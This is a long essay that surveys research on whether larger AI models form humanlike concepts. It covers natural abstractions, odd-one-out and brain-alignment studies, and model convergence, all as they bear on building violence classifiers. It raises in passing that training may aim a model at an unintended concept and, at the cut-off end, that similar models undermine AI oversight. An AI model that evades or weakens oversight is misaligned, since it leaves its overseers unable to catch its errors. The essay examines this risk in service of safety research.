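Olah made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to convey "a vague intuition". People have often cited it as if it were a finding, and in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* he asked them not to take it too seriously. He based it on a handful of informal observations. A model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer (a stage of computation between input and output) and very hard to understand if it has one. Larger models for digits or small images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a well-known image model from 2012, is easier than those, and the later InceptionV1 is easier still.

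Olah listed several explanations for this pattern besides confused concepts, and suspected a mixture. Models trained on easy datasets may memorise them, and the resulting features are hard to interpret. Networks may also store more features than they have neurons by letting them overlap (superposition). A model with less overlap would look easier to interpret even if its concepts were no better. These effects could also interact, since a feature that detects one memorised case is rarely active and therefore easy to store in superposition. The pattern might also be peculiar to image models.

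Neel Nanda, who also studies the insides of networks, thought the graph was wrong for language models. The smallest ones, with a single layer, are easier to understand than large ones, the opposite of what Olah had found for images. Nanda had also found that a tiny model trained on a form of arithmetic was very clean, and he guessed that words and numbers suit tidy rules better than pixels do. Olah agreed that language was different and thought superposition was the main cause.

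The alternatives matter because the graph measures how well people can understand a model, while a classifier depends on how closely the model's concepts match human ones. If superposition explains the dip, the human concept of injury could have been present throughout but hard to find. The dip would then be a problem for people who build probes, but not evidence that the model's concepts were confused. The horizontal axis is also doubtful because, as noted in the discussion, GPT-3 was already better than people in some respects and much worse in others, so a model has no single position on the curve.

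### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, rejects the hypothesis in its general form. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for his pessimism published by MIRI, the institute he co-founded, he calls the thinking of such an AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He also wrote that GPT-3's thinking would very likely not translate into anything a person could follow, even if we could see past the model's numbers.

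He gives little argument for this on the list, and the part about GPT-3 now looks less plausible. Wentworth and Lorell cite later research that found large amounts of recognisable structure in networks, including apparent representations of human concepts. This evidence is biased, however, because researchers recognise features that have human names and may overlook the rest.

Yudkowsky's comment on Wentworth's 2024 post is more specific and more persuasive. He would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons, because the concept is useful for predicting nature well. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, people judge whether something is "easy to understand" using a general notion of mental effort. An AI might not have that notion,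 and might instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective in this sense.

By this test, physical injury should be among the easier categories in safety policies, since whether a leg is broken depends only on the state of the leg. Safety policies also use words like "cruel", "degrading" and "manipulative", which look much harder because their boundaries depend on how people feel and on what they would accept if they understood what was going on.

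Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10–20% chance of being basically right. He restates the disagreement in a way that helps with classifiers: how long would a faithful translation of a human concept be in the AI's internal language? Elementary learning theory connects this length to the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. Suppose a rule takes L bits to write down, so that there are 2^L possible rules. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of texts has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples perfectly. To have a chance of at most δ that any such bad rule fits them all, it is enough that

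m ≥ (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, about 18,500 examples are enough to learn a 20-bit translation, and about 1.4 million are enough for a 2,000-bit one. The first number is well within the size of Redwood's dataset, and the second is eight times its size. Fewer examples might be enough, and these figures apply only to texts like the training ones, but they show why an alien ontology could matter long before translation became impossible.

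In his comment, Yudkowsky also doubts that present training methods can reliably aim an AI at the concept its builders intended, even if a short translation exists. This may be the more important point for classifiers. He guessed that it accounted for more of his disagreement with Wentworth, but Wentworth replied that he didn't expect ordinary training to achieve this either. So the two agree that a model can have the right concept and still be trained to use another.

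### Does human text settle the matter?

Language models have a more direct route to human concepts than the one in the gas example, because they learn by predicting what people write, and people write with human concepts. In another comment on Wentworth's post, a reader argued that anything closely tied to human behaviour depends on what goes on inside humans, so an efficient predictor of it should represent human values fairly explicitly. The values don't have to be consistent for this to work. Knowing an ideal helps to predict how people will try to reach it even when they can't quite express it, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict the mistakes students will make.

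This argument covers the cases that natural latents of the physical world leave out. A model that predicts arguments about film ratings has to learn something about what parents object to, and one trained on enough zombie fiction will learn that readers seldom mourn the zombies. The argument also weakens Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts, because even if an AI doesn't experience effort, it has been trained on millions of complaints about things being hard to understand.

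*AGI Ruin* anticipates the argument and replies that words reveal only the surface of human thought. The underlying processes never appear in any dataset, so a model can't copy them and would have to infer them by its own means, which may differ from ours. The reply has some force for judgements that people make easily but explain badly, such as whether something is violent. But a classifier only has to reproduce people's verdicts, which do get written down, and not the mental processes behind them. The reply is much stronger where the verdicts are also missing from the text, as with harms nobody has yet thought of.

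A more serious limit is that a model can predict people without using their concepts. One participant in the same discussion observed that a good actor can play a murderer convincingly without any urge to kill. Similarly, a classifier may not use what its underlying model has learned about people's idea of violence.

### What each view predicts

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, larger models should have more human concepts of anything that has consequences elsewhere in the world, and models built by different companies should become more alike. Classifiers should then need fewer examples and transfer better to unfamiliar settings. A model would still have to be told the rule for disputed cases such as zombies.

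The argument from human text predicts the same improvement for language models, including on conventions that people have written about often enough. It gives less reason to expect improvement in models trained only on images. It also suggests that a guard model given a written policy should do better on those conventions than a classifier that must infer them from examples.

On Yudkowsky's later account, the kind of category should matter at least as much as the size of the model. Classifiers for physical harm could keep improving while classifiers for manipulation or degradation stopped improving, or worked on familiar text but failed elsewhere. A test that covered only injury would not detect this difference.

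Olah's curve matches the hypothesis for models below human level and diverges from it above that level. So in any subject where people still do better than the models, a steady improvement across today's model sizes is consistent with both. The theorem on natural latents can't settle the question either, because its guarantee holds only where both agents make the same predictions, and a model that has overtaken people at some task no longer predicts what they would.

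## Do larger models group things more as people do?

Psychologists have spent decades comparing one person's concepts with another's, so they have tools for testing the prediction that larger models have concepts more like people's. They measure representational alignment, which is how far two systems, human or artificial, agree on which items are similar.

### How researchers measure agreement

A common test is the odd-one-out task, in which participants see three items and pick the one least like the other two. This shows which pair they consider most similar. In a rating task, participants score how similar items are. Feature norms record which properties people associate with a word, for instance how strongly "funeral" suggests emotion or movement. Researchers also record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, and check how well a model's activations on the same text predict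 the recordings.

Much of this work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, give "cat, dog, candelabra" as a triplet with an obvious answer and "knife, table, candelabra" as an ambiguous one. To find a model's answer, they compare its representations of the three photographs by cosine similarity:

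cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and |x| is the length of x drawn as an arrow. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction. In an invented example, a model represents the knife as (4, 1), the table as (1, 3) and the candelabra as (2, 3). The similarity is 0.54 for knife and table, 0.74 for knife and candelabra, and 0.96 for table and candelabra. Table and candelabra are the most similar pair, so the model's odd one out is the knife.

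If 12 of 25 people also choose the knife, 8 the table and 5 the candelabra, the model agrees with 48% of them, and no other answer would do better. Because people often disagree, the best possible score on the whole dataset is about 67%, while guessing scores 33%.

Two systems can give identical odd-one-out answers and still draw the boundary of "violence" in different places, because similarity tests give little information about where a category ends. Redwood's labellers, for example, might all have agreed that a zombie is more like a vampire than like a chess set, yet their guide had different rules for zombies and vampires.

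### Image models

In 2022, size seemed to make almost no difference to how closely image models' groupings matched people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each model's odd-one-out score with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, and found a correlation of 0.099, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Models with the same training objective but different architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) had similar odd-one-out scores, although their ImageNet accuracy varied a good deal. Changing the objective while keeping the architecture fixed made a substantial difference to the score. The training data also made a substantial difference, and models trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections of photographs, agreed better with people.

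The models captured food and animals well but did poorly on royal and sports-related objects. A crown and a throne look nothing alike but are connected by the institution of monarchy. The concept of violence also groups things that look quite different, such as a stabbing and a poisoning.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation of the models' representations to people's choices. This can rescale and combine the numbers in a representation but can't add information. Agreement with people still rose substantially, both on new images and on two other sets of human judgements. The models therefore already had much of the information that people use but weighted it differently. This is encouraging for anyone building a classifier, because changing how a model weights information is much easier than teaching it new information.

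*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) summarises a follow-up in which Muttenthaler's group trained on human choices and added a second objective that preserved each image's nearest neighbours in the original model. The new representations matched human judgements better and improved performance on several vision tasks.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) measured how well 86 model representations predicted the choices people made while learning something new. All but one did better than chance, and large model size was one of the factors associated with closer agreement. However, the models that did well here tended to do badly on ClickMe, a dataset that measures agreement about individual parts of an image, so a larger image model can be more human by one measure and less human by another.

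### Seventy-seven language models and a banjo

Language models can answer questions, so researchers can give them nearly the same task as people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Each question named one object and asked which of two others was more similar to it.

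From each model's answers, the researchers built a map with 30 dimensions that placed similar objects close together. They had a human map based on 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and computed

R² = 1 − (squared distance that remains) / (squared spread of the human map).

A perfect match scores 1, and a map with every object at the centre scores 0.

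Larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between alignment and parameter count was 0.45, so size alone accounts for about a fifth (0.45²) of the variation between models. But size had no significant effect in a regression that included all the models' properties. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. The width of a model's layers and the length of text it can accept also remained significant.

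This is weaker evidence against scale than it may seem, because developers make models larger partly by widening their layers. A regression that includes both width and size may therefore attribute some of the effect of overall size to width. Studdiford and colleagues found only low to moderate overlap among their predictors, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The effect of instruction tuning is also hard to interpret. A model without it is trained to continue text, so it may answer badly because it doesn't process the question as something to answer. Alignment correlated at 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following test. The alignment of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model rose from 0.18 to 0.35 after its first stage of instruction tuning, then fell to 0.24 after a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. It seems unlikely that the model's concepts changed that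 much each time, so some of these gains and losses probably reflect how well it expressed the concepts it already had.

GPT-5.4's groupings matched people's less closely than those of some open models that score far lower on reasoning tests. FastText, an old and much smaller system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well. Evidently a model doesn't need to be very large to group everyday objects as people do, so larger models have little room to improve.

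### Harder questions give a steeper trend

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, assembled from 258 published experiments on common sense. Participants had judged, for example, what somebody intended, what caused an accident and who was to blame. The researchers gave the same materials to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times each. Their main measure is the squared correlation (R²) between the models' average answers and people's.

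Among the open-weight models, the correlation between size and fit was 0.81 for experiments presented as text, 0.81 for video and about 0.74 for images. Larger models also tend to be newer, so better training methods could have produced the same pattern. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues fitted

fit = β_size · log₁₀(parameters) + β_time · (release date) + error.

The coefficient β_size estimates how much the fit improves when a model has ten times as many parameters but the same release date. It was positive and highly significant for text, images and video. Once the equation included size, release date made no significant difference to the fit for text or images, and only a small one for video.

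This is the best evidence for scale, though the regression includes only two factors. It doesn't separate size from the amount of training data or from the care a company takes with its largest models. It also leaves out the leading commercial models, because the companies that make them don't publish their sizes.

The trend may be steeper than in the banjo test because the questions are harder. A model can't identify who is to blame if it can't follow the story, and small models easily lose track. If this explanation is right, part of the improvement with size is in comprehension, and the concept of blame may have changed less.

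Even the best models still differ a lot from people. The highest R² was 0.59 for text, while the averages of two groups of people agreed at 0.93. Over the same two years, scores on mathematics and coding tests rose much faster. Wu and colleagues suggest that training suits those subjects better because a program can check the answers.

They also considered whether the gap might exist because the models outperformed people. Only 11 of the experiments reported participants' accuracy. On those, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73% and people 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the model's answers were most humanlike where its accuracy was highest relative to people's. So superior ability doesn't explain the gap. But these experiments can't test Olah's prediction that concepts become stranger above human level, because the model didn't exceed that level.

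Careless conversion of the old experiments doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 experiments on the researchers' platform, their averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model could sometimes name the paper an experiment came from, but this was not significantly related to how closely it matched people.

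### Emotion and living things

A model's average fit with human judgements can improve while its fit on particular concepts does not. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) split word meaning into ten dimensions, including perception, movement, emotion, causality and animacy (whether a word suggests something alive). Twenty Mandarin speakers and five models rated 766 nouns and verbs on each dimension. The models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers ranked in that order using outside estimates of their size.

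Higher-ranked models agreed better with people on eight of the ten dimensions. The trend was not significant for emotion (p = 0.083) or animacy (p = 0.211).

To study communication between brains, Hong and colleagues then used the ratings to predict listeners' brain activity from a speaker's. One person told eight stories while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brain, and 22 listeners later heard recordings of the stories in the same scanner. All five models' ratings predicted the listeners' activity about as well as the human ratings did, but the human ratings accounted for only part of the models' predictive success. That share grew with model rank on every dimension except emotion and causality, and it was smallest for emotion.

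Five models are very few from which to infer a trend. The regression on ratings has 100 points only because it compares each of the five models with each of 20 people, so its significance levels make the effect of scale look better established than it is. With so few models, the lack of a significant trend for emotion doesn't show that no trend exists. Agreement on emotion could also be flat because it was high from the start, but the low overlap in the brain data makes that unlikely.

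Hong and colleagues think that emotion and animacy lag because people learn these concepts through bodies and relationships, while models learn mostly from text. They cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that models were especially weak on the sensory and motor features of human concepts, and matched people better when their training included images. Other results only partly support this explanation. In Hong and colleagues' own ratings, agreement on perception and movement rose with model rank. Studdiford and colleagues found that models trained on both images and text matched people slightly worse after allowing for other factors, although they tested few such models.

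Text can also convey more of how people experience the world than one might expect. Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. The larger models treated years as more alike the further they lay from the present, much as the Weber–Fechner law says that people notice differences less as quantities grow. Li and colleagues found a similar uneven structure in three separate models that turn text into numbers, and concluded that the models built on structure already present in the training text. However, people write about dates constantly, and they may spell out much less of what makes a scene feel cruel.

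### Small models that match people better

All these language-model results are based on the models' answers, but for anyone building a probe, it matters whether the activations show the same pattern. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined the representations of more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. It compared them with people's judgements, from classic 1970s experiments, of 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture.

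The researchers used an algorithm to sort each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how closely the clusters matched those categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 when each was scored at its best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

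BERT-large is an encoder, a model that processes a whole text at once and builds a representation of it. Most chatbots use decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next word. The difference between BERT-large and the decoders was larger for typicality, which is how good an example of a category people consider an item to be. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close each one's representation was to that of its category name, then compared this ranking with people's. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoders.

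The experiment shows that human categories are not always easier to find in a larger model's representations. Large decoders may still have these categories. Nobody asked the models whether a penguin is a typical bird, and a large decoder may well answer correctly even if the distance between its representations of the two words doesn't reflect that knowledge. Most of the typicality results also come from the input layer, before the model has done any processing. A developer who switches from a small encoder to a large decoder may therefore need a better way of reading the activations.

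Nor is an encoder enough by itself, since Redwood built its injury classifier on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models organise concepts to compress information, while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly. Their evidence is a score that adds the number of bits needed to identify items from their clusters to the spread of items within each cluster. Every model's clusters scored better than the human categories. But the spread is a distance between the model's own representations, and the clustering algorithm minimises exactly that distance. The human categories had little chance of scoring better, so this result is poor evidence of a deep difference.

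### More numbers to fit with

Brain recordings seem to offer a more direct comparison, and larger models have often matched them better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used fMRI, which tracks blood flow. In most of them, researchers fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from a model's activations, then tested it on new data. Three of the research groups in the review found that larger models gave better predictions. One of these found that each doubling of model size improved the predictions by about the same amount.

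However, larger models usually also have longer lists of activations, which give the formula more numbers to work with. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested how much this matters. They first reproduced the usual result with 25 models, whose lists ranged from 768 to 9,216 numbers. Larger models gave significantly better predictions on three of five datasets of reading times and brain scans. One of these datasets had about 308 training sentences per person in one experiment and 195 in another, far fewer sentences than the formula had numbers to work with.

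They then repeated the test with untrained networks, whose parameters are random. On four of the five datasets, these networks' predictions also improved with size. Even a random network preserves some simple information, such as a sentence's length and its position in a passage, which helps predict how the brain responds.

The part that comes from learning language is therefore

contribution of training = score of trained model − score of untrained model of the same size.

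For example, suppose a small model scores 0.04 before training and 0.10 after, while a large one scores 0.13 before and 0.14 after. The large model predicts better, but training adds only 0.01 to its score, compared with 0.06 for the small model. Lin and colleagues found this pattern using untrained models of up to 66 billion parameters as controls. Training contributed less as models grew, and on most datasets its contribution reached zero at a few billion parameters.

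They suggest that larger models may process sentences less as people do. A more cautious reading is possible, because noise in brain recordings limits how well anything can predict them. If a large random network already comes close to that limit, training can add little. Lin and colleagues also cite a study that controlled for length differently, by selecting the same number of units from every model, and found no trend in either direction. With proper controls, these two studies found either no benefit from scale or a decline. López-Cardona and colleagues discuss Lin and colleagues' result and still conclude that the overall evidence supports a benefit, but most of the positive studies they cite did not control for length.

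The objection doesn't apply to the tests based on answers, because larger models gained no extra numbers in them. Studdiford and colleagues gave every model a map with 30 dimensions, whatever its size. Hong and colleagues used ten ratings per word for every model, and Wu and colleagues compared answers directly. The positive trends in these tests are therefore not products of curve fitting, though they have other weaknesses, such as the overlap between size and training methods.

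### What about violence?

Whether a scene is violent depends on whether someone capable of being hurt is hurt and, under many definitions, on intention. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain from scale on the dimensions of animacy and emotion, and Studdiford and colleagues found closer agreement on furniture and containers than on animals and food. An improvement in average alignment therefore may not extend to violence.

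However, when Studdiford and colleagues repeated their test on emotion words, models with wider layers again agreed more closely with people, with a correlation of 0.56. The two results are compatible because judging how emotional the word "knife" is differs from judging whether grief is more like sadness or anger. Both tests also used single words, whereas a classifier receives whole passages, in which the context usually makes it clear whether a knife is a kitchen tool or a weapon.

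*CogGym* comes closer to the judgements that a violence classifier needs, since it includes experiments on moral judgement, causes and other people's thoughts. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people better on the moral experiments than on physical reasoning, its weakest area. Within every topic, though, it matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes when both came from the same paper. The trend with model size pools all the topics, so larger models could match people much better on physical reasoning but no better on blame, or the reverse.

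López-Cardona and colleagues describe an attempt to make small encoders more human by training them on either moral reasoning data or brain recordings. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' match to brain activity or their performance on the moral task.

An odd-one-out test could address violence directly, using triplets such as a stabbing, a poisoning and a surgical operation. People who group these by intent to harm will pick the operation, while those who group them by the use of a blade will pick the poisoning. If larger models of the same family picked the operation more often, their representations would be moving towards the distinction a classifier needs. Researchers could choose many triplets for which grouping by weapons, blood, intention or injury gives different answers, and test people and models of several sizes on them.

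People would disagree about some of these triplets, as they do about real moderation decisions, and models reproduce disagreement badly. Wu and colleagues found that a model asked the same question repeatedly gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose 60% of people call a passage violent and a model does so every time. The model agrees with the majority, but its answers don't reflect the 40% who disagree. This mismatch scores about 0.24 on the researchers' scale for multiple-choice questions, where 0 means identical distributions of answers and 1 means no overlap.

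The researchers therefore asked the models to predict how people's answers would be distributed. The best model's average mismatch on text was then 0.10, compared with 0.05 between two groups of people, and larger open-weight models had smaller mismatches. A company could ask a guard model what share of readers would call a passage violent, and send passages likely to divide readers to a human moderator.

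## Do different models converge on the same concepts?

If the world favours certain concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis claims, models built by different companies should become more alike as they improve. Researchers can test this by comparing models with each other, without collecting human judgements. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a good enough model trained on either should recover the same world behind them.

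### Why models might become alike

Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one, while small networks fall short of it in different ways. Finally, training tends to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows stronger with size, which would stop large models from each fitting the data in a different, elaborate way.

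They also worked out an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best representation makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

For example, if knives appear in 1% of scenes, wounds in 2% and both in 0.2%, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 10. If every event produced exactly one photograph and one sentence, and no two events shared a photograph or a sentence, these frequencies would be identical in pictures and text. An image model and a text model would then learn the same similarities.

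Real photographs and sentences don't match up like this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a sentence can't fully convey a solar eclipse. They expect two models to agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Consistent with this, language models in a preliminary test agreed better with image models when the captions were more detailed.

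Even if models converged perfectly in this way, they would converge on which things occur together. They would represent knives and wounds as similar because both appear in the same scenes, but a wound is evidence of violence and a knife in a kitchen is not. A classifier could still learn to separate the two, but the shared representation would not separate them by itself.

### Counting shared neighbours

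Huh and colleagues mainly measured agreement with mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, we find the k items that each model represents as most similar to it, and count how many of them the two models have in common. The score is the average share over all n items:

agreement = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B.

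With k = 3, the nearest neighbours of a passage about a stabbing might be passages about a shooting, a poisoning and a bar fight in model A, and about a shooting, a bar fight and a surgical operation in model B. The models share two of the three neighbours, so the passage scores 2/3. If a passage about a dentist scores 1/3 and one about a chess game scores 2/3, the average over the three passages is 5/9, or about 0.56. The order of the neighbours and their exact distances don't affect the score.

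The original study compared 78 image models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks were more alike by this measure. Huh and colleagues then compared image models with language models, giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models.

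The match was still far from complete. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, so with ten neighbours, the models shared fewer than two on average. This is more than chance, since unrelated representations would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

### What remains after correcting for size

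Other measures compare the whole geometry of two representations. The most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of items, even unrelated ones. Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred to compare neighbours, partly because it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are.

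*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a model's size can inflate such scores in two ways. Wider models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and with a limited number of items, even unrelated sets of long lists appear somewhat similar under CKA. Predicting brain activity from larger models has a similar problem. Deeper models inflate scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The number of chances for a lucky match rises from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

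To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the pictures no longer matched their captions, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show how high a score can get by chance. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

corrected = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. For instance, an observed score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

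They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those items did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on local neighbourhoods. They described it as a refinement of the original, which seems right because Huh and colleagues' main results already used neighbours, so the correction changes them little.

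Shuffling removes agreement that arises by chance, but it doesn't show whether the remaining agreement concerns anything important. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent alignment may reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. For example, if two models both group captions by length, their agreement will disappear when the items are shuffled, so it will count as genuine.

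### Relations or distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the conclusion that convergence is only local. The two measures that Gröger and colleagues contrasted differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the contrasting results.

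To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that joins every item, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. On the same kinds of image and language models, this overlap also grew with ability after the correction for size. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

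However, much of the spanning tree reflects local structure. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. A high correlation with a neighbour measure is therefore not very surprising, and this is only modest evidence that models agree about how distant groups of items fit together.

The result on distances is more convincing. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight that fell as the two models disagreed about its length:

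w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / t)

D_A and D_B are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling. A smaller t makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1, and below 0.0001 when t is 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour scores fell on average to 86%, 39% and 6% of their original value, and the tree scores fell almost identically.

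Scores rose less with model ability as the test became stricter. This matters more than the overall drop in scores, which any stricter test would produce. Better models agreed more about which items belong together, but there was much less evidence that they were converging on the same distances between items. However, the strictest settings require more precision than most uses of a representation would need.

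All the language models in these two studies come from families released by 2023, so the trends stop well short of today's systems.

### Low agreement among close neighbours

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (October 2026), Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models on ordinary sentences. For each model, they ranked the distances between all pairs of sentences, then correlated these rankings between pairs of models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all sentence pairs, but only about 0.10 for pairs within the smallest neighbourhoods, covering 0.5% of the sentences, and 0.31 for neighbourhoods covering 20%. These results seem at first to be the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found.

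Wu and Khosla explain that the findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement rises as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla asked whether two given models agree more about near sentences or about all sentences. For example, two weak models might score 0.05 on near sentences and 0.50 on all sentences, while two strong models score 0.15 and 0.50. Both pairs agree less about near sentences than about all sentences, but only the agreement about near sentences is higher for the strong models.

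The studies also measured different things. Two models with the same ten neighbours for every sentence would get a perfect mutual-neighbour score even if they ranked the ten in opposite orders. Wu and Khosla's measure would give them a lower score because of the difference in order. We would expect low agreement about the order of close neighbours if models converge on relations and not on distances.

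Noise may explain part of the low score, because close neighbours have similar distances and a little noise can change their order. But Wu and Khosla showed with artificial data that their measure can also give higher scores locally than globally, so the method doesn't always produce lower local scores.

The difficult cases for a violence classifier are often pairs of similar events, such as a stabbing and an emergency operation with a kitchen knife. High overall agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that they would treat these cases the same way.

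*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so the models' capacity alone is unlikely to explain how well they align. In other experiments, Wu and Khosla showed how much the choice of sentences matters by giving one model the original sentences and the other an altered version, then measuring how much agreement remained.

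- Paraphrasing the sentences reduced the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling their words reduced it to 0.22.
- Adding or removing a negation, as in "nobody is riding the bicycle" and "a person is riding the bicycle", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18.
- Swapping who did what to whom, as in "the president advised the doctor" and "the doctor advised the president", barely changed it.

The last result shows that two models can score well on this measure even if they represent who was hurt differently. The measure compares each sentence with many unrelated ones, and a sentence about a president and a doctor stays far from one about a bicycle even when the attacker and victim are swapped. The result doesn't show that the models fail to distinguish attacker from victim.

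### Agreeing with each other and not with people

If two models agree closely, they are about equally close to the human concept, but that could mean equally far away. Let c₁ and c₂ be two models' concepts of violence and h the human category. By the same reasoning as for the error inequality,

|P(c₁ ≠ h) − P(c₂ ≠ h)| ≤ P(c₁ ≠ c₂).

As the models converge, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so their distances from people become equal, but nothing makes those distances small.

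Image models may become more alike as they improve without matching people any better. In one study, the more competent models were more like each other, but Muttenthaler and colleagues had found almost no link between a model's accuracy and its match with people. The two studies used different models and measures, so this is only suggestive.

Wu and Khosla's test with invented words is more direct. When both models received lists of meaningless strings, the correlation between them was still 0.31. Such lists express no human concepts, so the models must share something else, perhaps a sensitivity to spelling or to how software splits words into pieces.

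Models can also be alike because of how people build them. Huh and colleagues point out that developers often aim for humanlike systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, found signs that design matters. They trained small models to predict what would happen next in simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze or pushing an object, and gave each model a different ready-made vision system. Models whose vision systems used the transformer design, which most language models also use, generally became more alike during training, but the one with an older convolutional design did not. That model was also much worse at some of the tasks, which could partly explain this, although the researchers thought similarity was partly independent of skill.

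It is therefore hard to say what the models are converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly on the grounds that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so models' representations cannot come to match it. A more practical difficulty for safety classifiers is that shared training data could produce the same agreement as a shared reality. Language models learn from much of the same text, and even an image model trained without labels learns from pictures that people chose to take.

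### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Representations are only indirect evidence about classifiers, so comparing models' answers also helps. Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right. A fair comparison therefore has to focus on their mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

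κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

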